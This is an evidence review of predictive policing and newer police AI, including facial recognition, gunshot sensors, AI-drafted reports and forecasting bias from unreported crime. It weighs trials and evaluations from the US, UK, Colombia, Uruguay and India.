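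In December 2024, just before trial, the sheriff settled and admitted three constitutional violations. Deputies had gone beyond what any visitor may do at a private door (Fourth Amendment), interfered with family relationships (First Amendment) and infringed the plaintiffs' liberty without due process (Fourteenth Amendment). The sheriff also promised never to restart the program, a promise that a federal court can enforce. The plaintiffs received $105,000 in total, which a sheriffs' insurance fund paid, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

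The settlement did not depend on whether the list was accurate. Even a perfect forecast would not have made the visits lawful.

In England, Avon and Somerset Police dropped at least two risk-scoring models after staff at Bristol City Council decided they could no longer trust the results, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*. Its parent organization, Liberty, supports a legal challenge to the program. The police had not announced the decision, so other cancellations may well have gone unreported.

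### What became of the software

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, shut down in 2023 and sold parts of its business to SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter), which already owned HunchLab. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that this gave one company both of the best-known American products, and called on cities to ban them. According to the R Street Institute, SoundThinking took on Geolitica's clients and now includes prediction in a wider set of products.

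One of these products, ResourceRouter, helps departments plan patrols. SoundThinking (2025) says that ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled in 2024 and attributes the growth to staff shortages and new features for officers in the field. This growth is not evidence that patrols planned with ResourceRouter reduce crime, and PredPol also grew quickly at first.

Police departments also kept some functions of the cancelled programs. Chicago police still make warning visits to people they consider at risk, but choose them by other means. The Los Angeles police now describe their approach as "data-informed, community-focused policing" in a 2021 guidebook of that name. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told the National Academies workshop that predictive tools are "being renamed and repositioned" and could soon be standard police technology.

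### Do the cancellations show that the tools failed?

The table sorts the endings by their most likely main reason, which is not always the one the police gave.

| Program | Ended | Main reason | Other reasons | Evidence on crime at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, PredPol | 2017, ban in 2020 | Change of strategy | Public opposition, no proven benefit | No controlled test |
| Kent, PredPol | 2018 | No visible benefit | Change of strategy, lack of officer time | Accurate forecasts, unknown effect on crime |
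| Palo Alto and Mountain View, PredPol | By 2019 | No visible benefit | Cost | No known evaluation |
| Los Angeles, LASER | 2019 | Data quality | Public opposition | Pilot studies by the program's co-designer |
| Chicago, risk models | 2019 | Cost (end of grant) | Data quality | No benefit found for version 1, versions 2 to 5 untested |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | 2020 | Cost | Public opposition, no visible benefit | Trial found no clear advantage over analysts |
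| Pasco County, offender list | By 2024 | Legal challenge | Public opposition | No known evaluation |
| Avon and Somerset, two models | Not announced | Data quality | Unknown | No known evaluation |

No department in the table cancelled a program because a controlled study had shown it did not work. Chicago kept its list for three years after RAND found no benefit, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol after its developers presented a trial of the software as a success.

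The complaint that the software brought no visible benefit is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the software prevented 4 percent more crime than an analyst's map, as the slopes in the Los Angeles trial imply, the police chief of a city with 1,000 burglaries and car thefts a year probably wouldn't notice, because the yearly total varies by about that much by chance.

Officers are better able to judge whether a forecast gives them new information. Palo Alto complained that its forecasts did not, which fits the Los Angeles data, where the software's list of boxes barely changed from day to day.

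The Los Angeles and Chicago police departments had years to test whether their programs worked. Los Angeles had PredPol for about nine years, and Chicago ran its models for seven. Either department could have fixed its selection rules, logged what officers did and left some areas or people out of the program for comparison. Supporters of the tools could argue that most programs ended for money or politics before anyone could know whether they worked. The dates and stated reasons in both cities fit that argument quite well, but it understates the departments' responsibility for the lack of evidence.

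Some departments removed their own comparison groups. Atlanta tested PredPol in two police zones in 2013, and crime fell by 8 and 9 percent there while it rose in the others, according to the R Street Institute. The department then extended the software to the whole city. Results from two zones were already weak evidence, and the expansion left no zones without the software to test whether the difference would last.

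Public opposition is also a legitimate reason to end a program, whatever its effect on crime. Crime statistics don't measure the harm to people who lose trust in the police or whose homes officers visit repeatedly. The Los Angeles police could not show enough benefit to outweigh these harms, and nothing in the trial data suggests that the city lost much protection from crime by giving up PredPol.

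## What does the record say about newer police AI?

Most of the AI that police adopted in 2025 and 2026 does not forecast crime. Some tools flag drivers as suspicious or pick wanted people out of a crowd, while others detect gunfire or draft officers' reports. Researchers have run good studies of gunshot sensors and report-writing software, but have done much less research on the tools that flag people for police to stop.

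### Flagging drivers as suspicious

The US Border Patrol uses cameras to record license plates across the country and an algorithm to pick out vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious. The Associated Press uncovered the program in an investigation that PBS published as *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025). A follow-up, OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025), adds that the agency hid some cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and could also use plate data from other police agencies and private companies.

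After a flag, agents can ask local police to make what they call a "whisper" stop. The officer often pulls the car over for an ordinary reason such as speeding or window tint, according to the Latin Times.

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams do something similar with financial records. A post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes the case of Kyle Olson. A Border Patrol agent found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in law enforcement databases. Local police then stopped Olson as he drove across Montana, citing an obstructed license plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. A document by the agent describes a person reviewing databases, so it is unclear how much software contributed to the selection.

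Nobody has published an evaluation of either program. The simplest evaluation would compare how often officers find evidence of a serious crime in stops of flagged cars and in ordinary traffic stops on the same roads. Even that is difficult when officers record a pretext as the reason for a stop. If the file lists an obstructed plate and the officer finds nothing, the stop does not count as a false alarm for the algorithm. The public mostly hears about the stops that go to court, which are the ones where police found something.

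These programs will probably raise many false alarms because drug couriers are a tiny share of the drivers on any road. Lists of future killers had the same problem, since killers are also rare. KeyCrime, the Milan software, began with a robbery and a victim who had seen the robber, whereas these programs start with no reported crime.

Immigration officers use a similar score. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It maps possible deportation targets and rates how likely each address is to be right. One officer testified that an ELITE lead was behind a raid in Oregon, but did not know what data the recommendation came from. Chicago's commanders were in a similar position when they received their list of 426 names.

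### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software scores the similarity of each pair of faces and alerts an officer if the score reaches a set threshold. The officer then checks the two images and decides whether to approach the person. Most people on the list are already wanted, so the tool is closer to KeyCrime than to a forecast of who will offend, and an arrest is a useful result in itself. London's police made 962 arrests this way in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

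The most informative tests come from Essex, in the east of England. The National Physical Laboratory (2026), the UK's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition software used there on recorded footage, and it recognized 89 percent of the people on the watchlist. When University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working police vans in the town of Chelmsford, the software recognized only 50.7 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Both studies found that conditions at the site affect performance. A force that buys the software based on the first figure should therefore expect to miss more wanted people than that figure suggests, perhaps half of them.

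The Cambridge test also found that the software recognized Black participants significantly more often than others. The laboratory's recognition rates differed in the same direction, at 94 percent for Black men and 86 percent for white men, but the gap was not statistically significant. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If each mistake had a one-in-four chance of falling on a Black participant, four or more out of six would happen about 4 percent of the time, which is suggestive, but six is a small sample.

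Essex Police paused the cameras after the Cambridge result, worked with the supplier on the software, and then resumed using them. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) concludes that neither study found that the software disproportionately misidentified anyone, which is hard to reconcile with those four mistakes. The force kept its threshold at 55, although the Cambridge researchers had suggested lowering it to reduce the racial gap. A lower threshold helps police find more wanted people but also leads them to stop more innocent ones.

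In 22 deployments after the pause, the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts. Officers stopped 143 people and arrested 57, according to Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The "no false matches" claim is unconfirmed for the other 30 alerts, because nobody stopped those people to check who they were.

False alerts are rare partly because the watchlists are short. In the laboratory's test, the software raised a false alert for one face in 57,000 when the watchlist had 1,800 images, and for one in 5,700 when it had 18,000. Essex's lists have around 2,200 names. If the rate kept rising in proportion to the list's size, a database of 10 million faces would produce a false match for about one person in ten. This is only an illustration, because police who search large databases for a match to a suspect's photograph use different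 settings, but it helps to explain why such searches cause more trouble. Laperruque counts at least three cases reported in the past year in which a wrong match put someone in jail for months.

### Do the cameras reduce crime?

The best-known claim about newer police AI comes from Croydon, south London, where police mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts for six months from October 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests, one false alert among more than 470,000 people, and a 10.5 percent fall in crime compared with the same period a year before.

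The press release gives no comparison area, so the fall may have happened across London. The cameras also ran only during 24 operations. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests imply about 100 hours of use, or 2 percent of the six months. The pilot could still have reduced crime if the arrests took prolific offenders off the street, or if offenders stayed away long after the officers had left. Comparing Croydon with similar town centers would be a first step towards finding out whether it did.

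The Cambridge researchers looked at crime in Essex. According to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, they found no noticeable effect during or after deployments. That is the group's summary of one part of the study, and the effect of a van that visits a town for a few hours would have to be very large to show up in crime figures.

No randomized trial seems to have tested whether facial recognition improves policing. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports that the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li reviewed earlier trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice and concluded that none had produced clear evidence of better policing. The trial in Nice had eight volunteers. In London and Wales, police tested the cameras on real crowds, so nobody could count the wanted people who walked past without an alert. Yeung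 and Li also cite evaluations that found London officers tended to approach anyone the system picked out, although a match is not enough by itself to detain someone.

A trial would be fairly easy to run. Essex made 77 deployments in about a year, and it could have listed more suitable days and places than it needed and randomly chosen which ones got the van. On the other days, it could have counted how many wanted people the same officers found by other means, such as visiting their homes. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 57 arrests in 22 deployments were a good use of officers' time.

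### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors detect the sound of gunfire and estimate where it came from, so police can respond even if nobody calls. The main supplier is SoundThinking. Chicago began with sensors covering about three square miles in 2012 and expanded them to 137 square miles, roughly 60 percent of the city, by May 2018.

*Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compares each group of police districts that got sensors with a weighted combination of districts that did not yet have them. The weights match the two on earlier trends in gun violence, to account for police putting sensors in the most violent districts first.

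The sensors had no significant effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other gun crimes or calls reporting shots. All four were 1 to 3 percent higher than in the comparison group. Police did recover about 11 percent more guns. The published percentages deserve some caution, because they imply that these districts had more fatal than non-fatal shootings, when non-fatal shootings were almost nine times as common.

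The sensors probably account for some of the extra guns recovered. Chicago was also opening its district intelligence centers in 2017, as the sensors spread, and these could explain the increase. But guns recovered rose by 8 percent in the original 2012 area too, years before the centers existed.

Earlier studies mostly agree. In Kansas City, Missouri, calls about shots fell by 22 percent in the area with sensors, but shootings, gun assaults and gun robberies did not change. The fall in calls is hard to interpret because residents may stop calling once they know that sensors alert the police. Two studies found much larger effects. Violent gun crime fell by 24 percent in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and gun assaults fell by 46 percent in Cincinnati. Connealy and colleagues treat these results as exceptions. Before their study, only the Kansas City evaluation had used statistical matching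 to choose its comparison areas, which is a reason to trust it more than the other two.

Gunshot sensors usually alert police after the shooter has finished, so officers who arrive sooner may find shell casings or a wounded person but have little chance of preventing the shooting. Eric Piza, one of the researchers, reports in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the sensors did not help police solve more cases either. The best remaining argument for the sensors is that they save the lives of people who would otherwise lie undiscovered, and a study of whether they do would be a fairer test.

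Chicago's mayor announced the end of the contract in February 2024, a few weeks after the researchers presented their results to city hall. During the election campaign, the mayor had already promised to end it, and the researchers do not claim that their findings caused the decision.

### Software that writes police reports

Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which uses a camera's audio to draft a police report. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, then corrects the draft and signs it. In an Axon press release, an officer said Draft One cut the time spent on reports by 82 percent.

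*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. The trial randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 43 to write reports as usual. It measured the time from opening a report in the police computer system to submitting it. The intervals below come from the paper's published standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Difference with AI | 95 percent interval |
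|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes shorter | 107 shorter to 48 longer |
| All 755, on a logarithmic scale | not comparable | 2% shorter | 20% shorter to 20% longer |
| Without the longest 5 percent | 47 minutes | 3 minutes longer | 4 shorter to 10 longer |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | less than 1 minute longer | 3 shorter to 4 longer |

The first row is the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, and by itself it shows very little. They had expected report times to vary by about 47 minutes, but the times varied by 519, presumably because some officers left reports open for a day or more. The logarithmic analysis includes every report but limits the influence of the longest, and it rules out savings much above 20 percent. This null result is therefore far more informative than those from Shreveport and Philadelphia, and it is incompatible with savings of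 82 percent.

Adams and colleagues suggest that the narrative is only part of the work of writing a police report. Officers also have to enter every witness, victim and piece of property in separate fields, and many already use templates for common incidents. Lieutenant Matthew Barter, one of the researchers, said officers spent so long correcting errors and adding missing facts that it was easier to type the reports themselves, according to Techdirt. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after a three-month trial for much the same reason, according to the EFF.

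Departments that measured the time savings themselves got very different results. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. If officers chose when to use the software, they may have used it for simple incidents, which take less time to write up anyway. Officers' impressions are unreliable, since many in Manchester thought the software was faster.

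The accuracy of these reports matters more than how long they take to write, because prosecutors and courts rely on them. In a later study, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without being told which 20 were drafted with AI. They could not tell which were which and found no overall difference in quality, but they rated the AI reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Because the officers rated five qualities, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.19, so the result is only a warning sign. The ratings also reflect only how accurate a report seemed to the officers. A better test would check each report against the camera footage and count the mistakes.

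### New forecasts in the UK

In August 2025, the UK government announced that it wanted an interactive map, working by 2030, to predict where knife crime and other offenses are likely in England and Wales. In January 2026, it announced plans for a national center, Police.AI, that will build and test AI for police. The government will spend £115 million on AI over three years and increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

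There is no outcome evaluation of the new map, and the older British evidence is thin. The best of it comes from Kent, where the police force could show only that its forecasts were accurate. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) write in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that evaluations of police AI in practice are rarely carried out or made public. They also write that evaluations of tools such as PredPol found no benefit for crime prevention, but the two studies they cite are RAND evaluations of programs in Shreveport and Chicago, neither of which used PredPol.

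In one study, 30 people, half of them police and most of the rest community representatives, rated 13 uses of AI in groups. All three groups that rated hot spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable in specific settings with rigorous checks. All four groups that considered predicting an individual's future offending said police should not use it, and they objected more to the idea itself than to how well it might work. Most participants were recruited through a police program on racial bias, so they do not represent the public. Still, their judgment fits the evidence. Forecasts of where crime will happen have at least not done worse than analysts, while people on Chicago's list had more contact with police and there was no sign that the list protected them.

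### Do stronger models make the old trials obsolete?

Chicago's police dismissed RAND's study of their list because they had moved on to a newer version. Any department can now dismiss a study of last year's AI for the same reason, and sometimes it will be right. University of Essex researchers observed six facial recognition trials in London, where only 8 of 42 matches were correct (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). When police later used facial recognition in Croydon, there was one false alert and 173 arrests. Shorter watchlists and stricter matching thresholds may explain some of the difference, but the software has clearly improved a great deal.

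The same argument applies to the Manchester trial. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and a current one should make fewer mistakes for officers to correct. It might also fill in the separate fields for witnesses and property, which Draft One left to officers. The trial is strong evidence about the product Axon sold in 2024 but much weaker evidence about its successors.

In both cases the recording already contains the information the software needs. Forecasting next week's burglaries is different because most of what determines them never enters a police file. That is why the neural networks and aftershock models described earlier improved so little on careful counts of past crime. A much stronger model could use more information, including camera footage and the text of old reports, and would probably do somewhat better.

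Suppose a newer model's flagged boxes contained three times as much crime as PredPol's did in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. That would be about 14 percent of the division's crime, or 1.2 of its 8.4 crimes a day. If patrols prevented half of those, crime would fall by a worthwhile 7 percent. But by 2019 officers were mostly just driving through the boxes, and a better model would not have changed that.

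A better model would not have helped much in Chicago either, because most commanders received the names without a plan for what to do next. It might even have done harm, since officers who trust a score more may question it less. Stronger models also can't fill in crimes missing from the data because nobody reported them. A stronger model trained on arrests will learn more exactly whom police tend to arrest.

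Benchmark accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a system works in police use. The best face-matching algorithms in the US government's tests miss fewer than 1 percent of matches, according to Policing Insight, while the cameras in Chelmsford missed half. These results come from different images and settings, so the gap does not show how much any one product's accuracy falls in use, but buyers usually see the benchmark figure.

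The old record suggests that better models could matter a lot for one use, linking crimes to the same offenders, as KeyCrime did. A model that compares thousands of recordings and witness statements might extend this to cities with many more robberies. Evaluators would have to test whether police solve more cases with it than without it, as Mastrobuoni did for KeyCrime, and how often it links the wrong person to a crime.

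Vendors now update their models too often for a department to learn much from a single trial. A department could instead maintain a comparison group by withholding a small share of its alerts at random, as in the Baden-Württemberg pilot, and continuing to do so with every new version. For tools that flag people as suspicious, officers would also have to record the real reason for each stop.

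## What is known where police are weak and little trusted?

Nearly every evaluation described so far took place in the United States or western Europe. Even *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a case study of Rio de Janeiro by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, opens its list of evaluation results with Shreveport and Los Angeles. The only randomized test of forecasting software anywhere else seems to be from Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay. There is better evidence from poorer countries on three things a forecast depends on: whether victims report crime, whether extra patrols prevent it, and whether police carry out a program they have agreed to.

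### Measuring weakness and distrust

A police force is weak if it has few officers and little money, keeps poor records, or cannot get officers to follow a plan. Distrust shows up in surveys and in how few victims report crimes. Other signs of weak institutions are that officers who abuse people go unpunished and that nobody outside the police can inspect their data.

In Bogotá, Colombia, 13 to 33 percent of crime victims, depending on the district, said they had reported the crime to the police. In the United States, victims reported 63 percent of robberies and 61 percent of aggravated assaults in 2018, but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults.

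Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, collected comparable figures for six places where they ran trials.

| Place | Residents who trust the police | Residents per officer | Yearly budget per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Catarina, Brazil | 79% | 473 | $56,000 |
| Medellín, Colombia | 47% | 333 | $18,000 |
| Monrovia, Liberia | 46% | 950 | $3,642 |
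| Sheikhupura region, Pakistan | 23% | 560 | $3,400 |
| Sorsogon, Philippines | 86% | 991 | $18,000 |
| Rural Uganda | 62% | 910 | unknown |

Weakness and distrust don't always go together. Medellín has the most officers for its population, but fewer than half of its residents trust them. Sorsogon has the fewest officers and the highest trust. Forecasting software has different problems in each, since a force like Medellín's could patrol the areas the software flags but may not know about many of the crimes the forecasts should be based on.

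### When victims do not call the police

Suppose a city has two districts, North with 100 street robberies a month and South with 60. People in North think the police are useless or corrupt, so only 15 percent of victims report the robbery, compared with 30 percent in South. Police files therefore show 15 robberies in North and 18 in South. A forecast based on those files will rank South higher, and a commander with one spare patrol will send it there.

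If the patrol halves robberies wherever it goes, it prevents 30 a month in South but would have prevented 50 in North. The mistake would not show in police records, because recorded robberies would fall by 9 in South and by only 7.5 in North. A chief who tried both would conclude that the forecast was right.

This problem differs from the urn model's feedback loop, which depends on officers discovering crimes themselves. PredPol's usual defense was that it relied on crimes reported by victims, but that does not help here.

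Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, measured how large the errors could be in Bogotá. They used a chamber of commerce survey that asks roughly 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims, 18 percent, and the lowest reporting rate, 13 percent. In Kennedy, a larger district, 13 percent of residents were victims and 28 percent of them reported it.

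Those rates and the districts' populations imply that Kennedy had about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but about 3.4 times as many reports.

The researchers then simulated six years of crime in Bogotá with an aftershock model like PredPol's, adjusted so that each district had the number of victims the survey implied. They randomly marked each crime as reported or unreported, according to the district's reporting rate. They trained one copy of the forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each copy picked the 50 riskiest one-kilometer squares, or about 6 percent of the city. The researchers repeated the whole exercise 50 times.

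The copy of the model given data on every crime put about the right number of hot spots in each district. The copy given data on only reported crime gave Usaquén 20 percent of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy 126 percent. A square in Kennedy needed an average of 0.27 crimes a day to be listed as a hot spot, while one in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims report, needed 0.73.

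Akpinar and colleagues got similar errors from a moving average of each square's past crimes, a very simple forecast, so the errors are not specific to the aftershock formula. An analyst who drew hot spots by hand from the same files would presumably make similar errors. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that software will fix the old map's problems, though not a reason to keep using that map.

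The simulation favored the software in one respect, because the forecasting model had the same form as the model that generated the crimes. The simulation was also simpler than a real city. Everyone in a district reported at the same rate, whatever the crime, and nobody was a victim more than once in six months.

### Can a survey correct the forecast?

A simple remedy is to divide each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This fully corrects the forecasts in the two-district example, where 15 / 0.15 = 100 and 18 / 0.30 = 60.

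Akpinar and colleagues tested a correction for unreported crime on Bogotá. It gave about the right number of hot spots in most districts, but often put them in the wrong squares within a district. In the district of Usaquén, for example, it applies the same factor to every square, although people on some streets report a larger share of crimes than people on others, and it has no data on which streets those are. The researchers concluded that a proper correction would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

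Even the district reporting rates are imprecise. If the 10,000 interviews were spread evenly over Bogotá's 19 districts, about 525 people answered in Usaquén. Roughly 95 of them would have been victims, and about 12 of those would have reported the crime. With so few victims, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 20 percent, so the right factor for Usaquén could be between 5 and 16.

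Police also cannot guess whether crime reports understate crime more in poor districts or in richer ones. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which people in disadvantaged neighborhoods were not consistently less likely to report crime. In one of those studies, victims were most likely to report assaults in which both the victim and the attacker were Black.

*Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) develops a way to fit an aftershock model when some crimes are missing from the data, and tests it on a similar simulation of Bogotá. More modestly, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas and flags unusual ones, but states that an unusual record is not a measure of missing crime. A police force could use the flagged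 areas to decide where to run a survey. However, if victims distrust the police equally across a group of similar areas, none of those areas will stand out.

In *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018) describe building an aftershock model for Bogotá and partly deploying it in the field. They cite earlier work in which a simplified version predicted crime there better than standard heat maps, while Akpinar and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a heat map did best. Accuracy tests on past police records can't settle which method is better at finding crime that victims don't report, because a forecast that misses crime in Usaquén will score well if the records miss it too.

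### How Delhi's crime map gets its data

Delhi's police began developing a Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) in 2015 with a data institute of India's space agency. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, by the digital rights lawyers' group SFLC.in, describes it as a web application for all of the city's police stations that maps hot spots and analyzes suspects and patterns of criminal behavior.

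*Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, by Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan, examines where the map's data comes from. Narayan describes some of their findings in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*. The staff who answered emergency calls believed that people in poor areas were always fighting among themselves, and that women there who reported sexual harassment mostly wanted to teach a man a lesson. Call takers with these beliefs can easily put a call in the wrong category, and the map then shows the wrong kind of crime.

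Calls can also be mapped to the wrong place. The police relied on a poor database of locations, and people in temporary settlements often have no standard address to give. If calls from a settlement are mapped to the nearest main road, the hot spot will appear on the road instead of in the settlement.

Many crimes in India never become official cases. Police turn only some of the complaints they receive into First Information Reports, the documents that open a case. In 2017 the national police database recorded these reports and each station's daily diary, but not most complaints. Officers therefore decide which of the crimes reported to them enter the data, and residents who expect them to do nothing have little reason to complain.

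This research shows how errors get into the map, but not how common they are or whether they send more or fewer police to poor areas. Labeling every dispute in a slum as a fight would exaggerate violence there, and dismissing harassment complaints would hide it. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that predictive policing reinforces, worsens and obscures existing inequalities of power. The Delhi findings are good evidence that a map can obscure them, since a commander looking at a dot cannot see the call taker's prejudice behind it. Showing that the map makes them worse would require data on where police went and what they did.

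An outsider could not do that study now. SFLC.in found almost no public information on how the police clean the data, handle missing records or check for errors.

### Montevideo: PredPol against local analysts

Uruguay's Interior Ministry bought a PredPol license in late 2013. Eticas Foundation's *Uruguay's Ministry of the Interior Invests in Predictive Policing* points out that the ministry classified the crime data it fed into the software, so citizens could not check the data. But unlike most buyers, the ministry let researchers test the software.

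The researchers randomly assigned half of Montevideo's police precincts to PredPol and half to the city's own crime analysts. CAF's *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015), a Latin American development bank's slides on the city's patrols, describes both methods. PredPol chose ten boxes per precinct and replaced them every eight hours. The analysts drew a heat map once a month and marked as many areas as they thought necessary. Under both methods, patrol cars moved between the marked places and spent 10 to 15 minutes at each.

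Crime did not differ significantly between the two groups of precincts, and the researchers judged the analysts more cost-effective. The trial could reliably detect only medium-sized differences in the crime rate, of at least a quarter of a standard deviation, so either method could still have a small advantage. The slides also describe the two methods as equally accurate. Surprisingly, a map redrawn once a month did as well as a forecast redrawn three times a day, though this fits the Los Angeles finding that the software's boxes barely changed from one day to the next.

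The police had serious trouble carrying out the planned patrols under either method. According to the slides, crime fell significantly when they met their targets. But as in the Los Angeles trial, officers may have had more time for patrols on quiet days.

In a second experiment, researchers randomly decided where and when a specially trained unit would patrol the chosen places in one precinct. The unit spent 20 percent more time at its assigned sites than officers without the training. In the shifts with the most crime, robberies were 30 percent lower, and crime also seemed to fall in nearby areas. In other shifts there was no clear benefit. The first experiment had found no gain from better software, but this one found a gain from better patrols, though it is hard to say how well one precinct represents the rest of the city.

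### Montevideo's dedicated patrols

The slides recommended a full-time patrol unit with extra pay and constant monitoring, and in April 2016 Uruguay created one. The Programa de Alta Dedicación Operativa (PADO) was hot spots policing without a commercial forecast. Analysts chose 120 stretches of street that covered 7 percent of Montevideo's area and had 43 percent of its robberies, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Montevideo Hot Spots Policing Program*. Officers patrolled them on foot in groups of two or three, at first from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m., and had few other duties.

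Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026), in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, estimated the program's effect from ten changes to its patrol areas between 2016 and 2018. They divided the city into cells 200 meters across and compared cells that joined the program with cells that never did. GPS signals from police radios showed how long officers actually spent in each cell.

When a cell joined, police presence rose by 763 minutes a week, or 48 percent. Robberies fell by 23 percent (95 percent interval roughly 14 to 32 percent) and did not rise detectably in neighboring cells.

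Analysts chose the cells, so some may have joined after a period of unusually high crime that would have ended anyway. Cabrera and colleagues found no sign of this in the four weeks before cells joined, but acknowledge they can't rule out selection based on earlier crime. An independent evaluation of the program's first year, using a different method, also found a 23 percent fall in its patrol areas.

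Preventing one robbery took about 230 hours of police presence. An average cell had one robbery every four weeks before it joined, so cutting that by a quarter prevents about one robbery every 18 weeks, and police spent nearly 13 extra hours a week in each cell. Because officers walked in groups, the total in officer-hours was two or three times as high.

The program also illustrates how misleading a city's crime totals can be. Robberies and thefts from pedestrians in Montevideo jumped from 15,093 in 2017 to 21,984 in 2018, while PADO was running with the same resources, and officials began to question whether it still worked. Chainey and Estévez-Soto (2024), in *One crime wave, three hypotheses*, examined daily crime counts for three possible explanations:

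- PADO had stopped working.
- New tablet computers let officers take reports on the street, so the police were recording more of the crime that happened.
- A reform in November 2017 meant that far fewer suspects waited for trial in prison.

A study of one city over time found that PADO was still reducing crime during 2017 and that the tablets had made a negligible difference. The increase in crime was strongly associated with the legal reform. The share of prisoners awaiting trial, which had never been below 63 percent since 2000, fell to 43 percent in 2018. The study can't fully separate the reform from other changes around the same time, but the authorities could easily have cancelled a useful program because of a change in the courts.

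The tablets could distort a forecast trained on crime reports. Before the police had them, victims could report a crime only at a police station, and half of the reports came more than an hour after the crime. With a tablet, half came within six minutes. The effect on Montevideo's totals was small, but a police force that gives tablets to officers in only some districts could create apparent hot spots there by making crime easier to report.

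### Extra patrols in Bogotá and Medellín

Randomized trials of patrols in Colombia had less encouraging results than PADO. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 trial in which Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to receive doubled police patrols, improved city services, both or neither for eight months. Streets with extra patrols got about six 15-minute visits a day, according to CEBCP.

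In a trial this dense, crime that moves from patrolled streets to comparison streets can distort the result. If two neighboring streets have 10 robberies each, and patrols on one push two robberies onto the other, which is in the comparison group, the patrolled street will have 8 and the comparison street 12. The program will seem to have cut robbery by a third, although the total is still 20. The researchers therefore measured crime on streets near the patrols separately, and used the random assignment to calculate how large a difference chance could produce.

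Patrols and services had modest, imprecisely estimated direct effects, and some crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* rules out that the two programs together reduced total crime by more than 2 to 3 percent. Homicides and rapes may have fallen by about 5 percent across the city. The researchers propose that a visible state presence deters crimes of passion more easily than planned ones, but they call this evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a city would gain more from patrols aimed at violence than from patrols aimed at the thefts and burglaries that most forecasting products target.

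Collazos, García and colleagues ran a similar trial in Medellín, described in *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*. They identified 967 high-crime stretches of street and randomly chose 384 for six months of extra patrols, with about seven 15-minute visits a day. Car theft fell by 11 percent. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Policing Experiment in Medellin Hot Spots* reports no direct effect on other crimes or on satisfaction with the police, although the gains were larger in the least safe areas. Crime did not move to nearby areas, and car theft and assault fell at neighboring hot spots.

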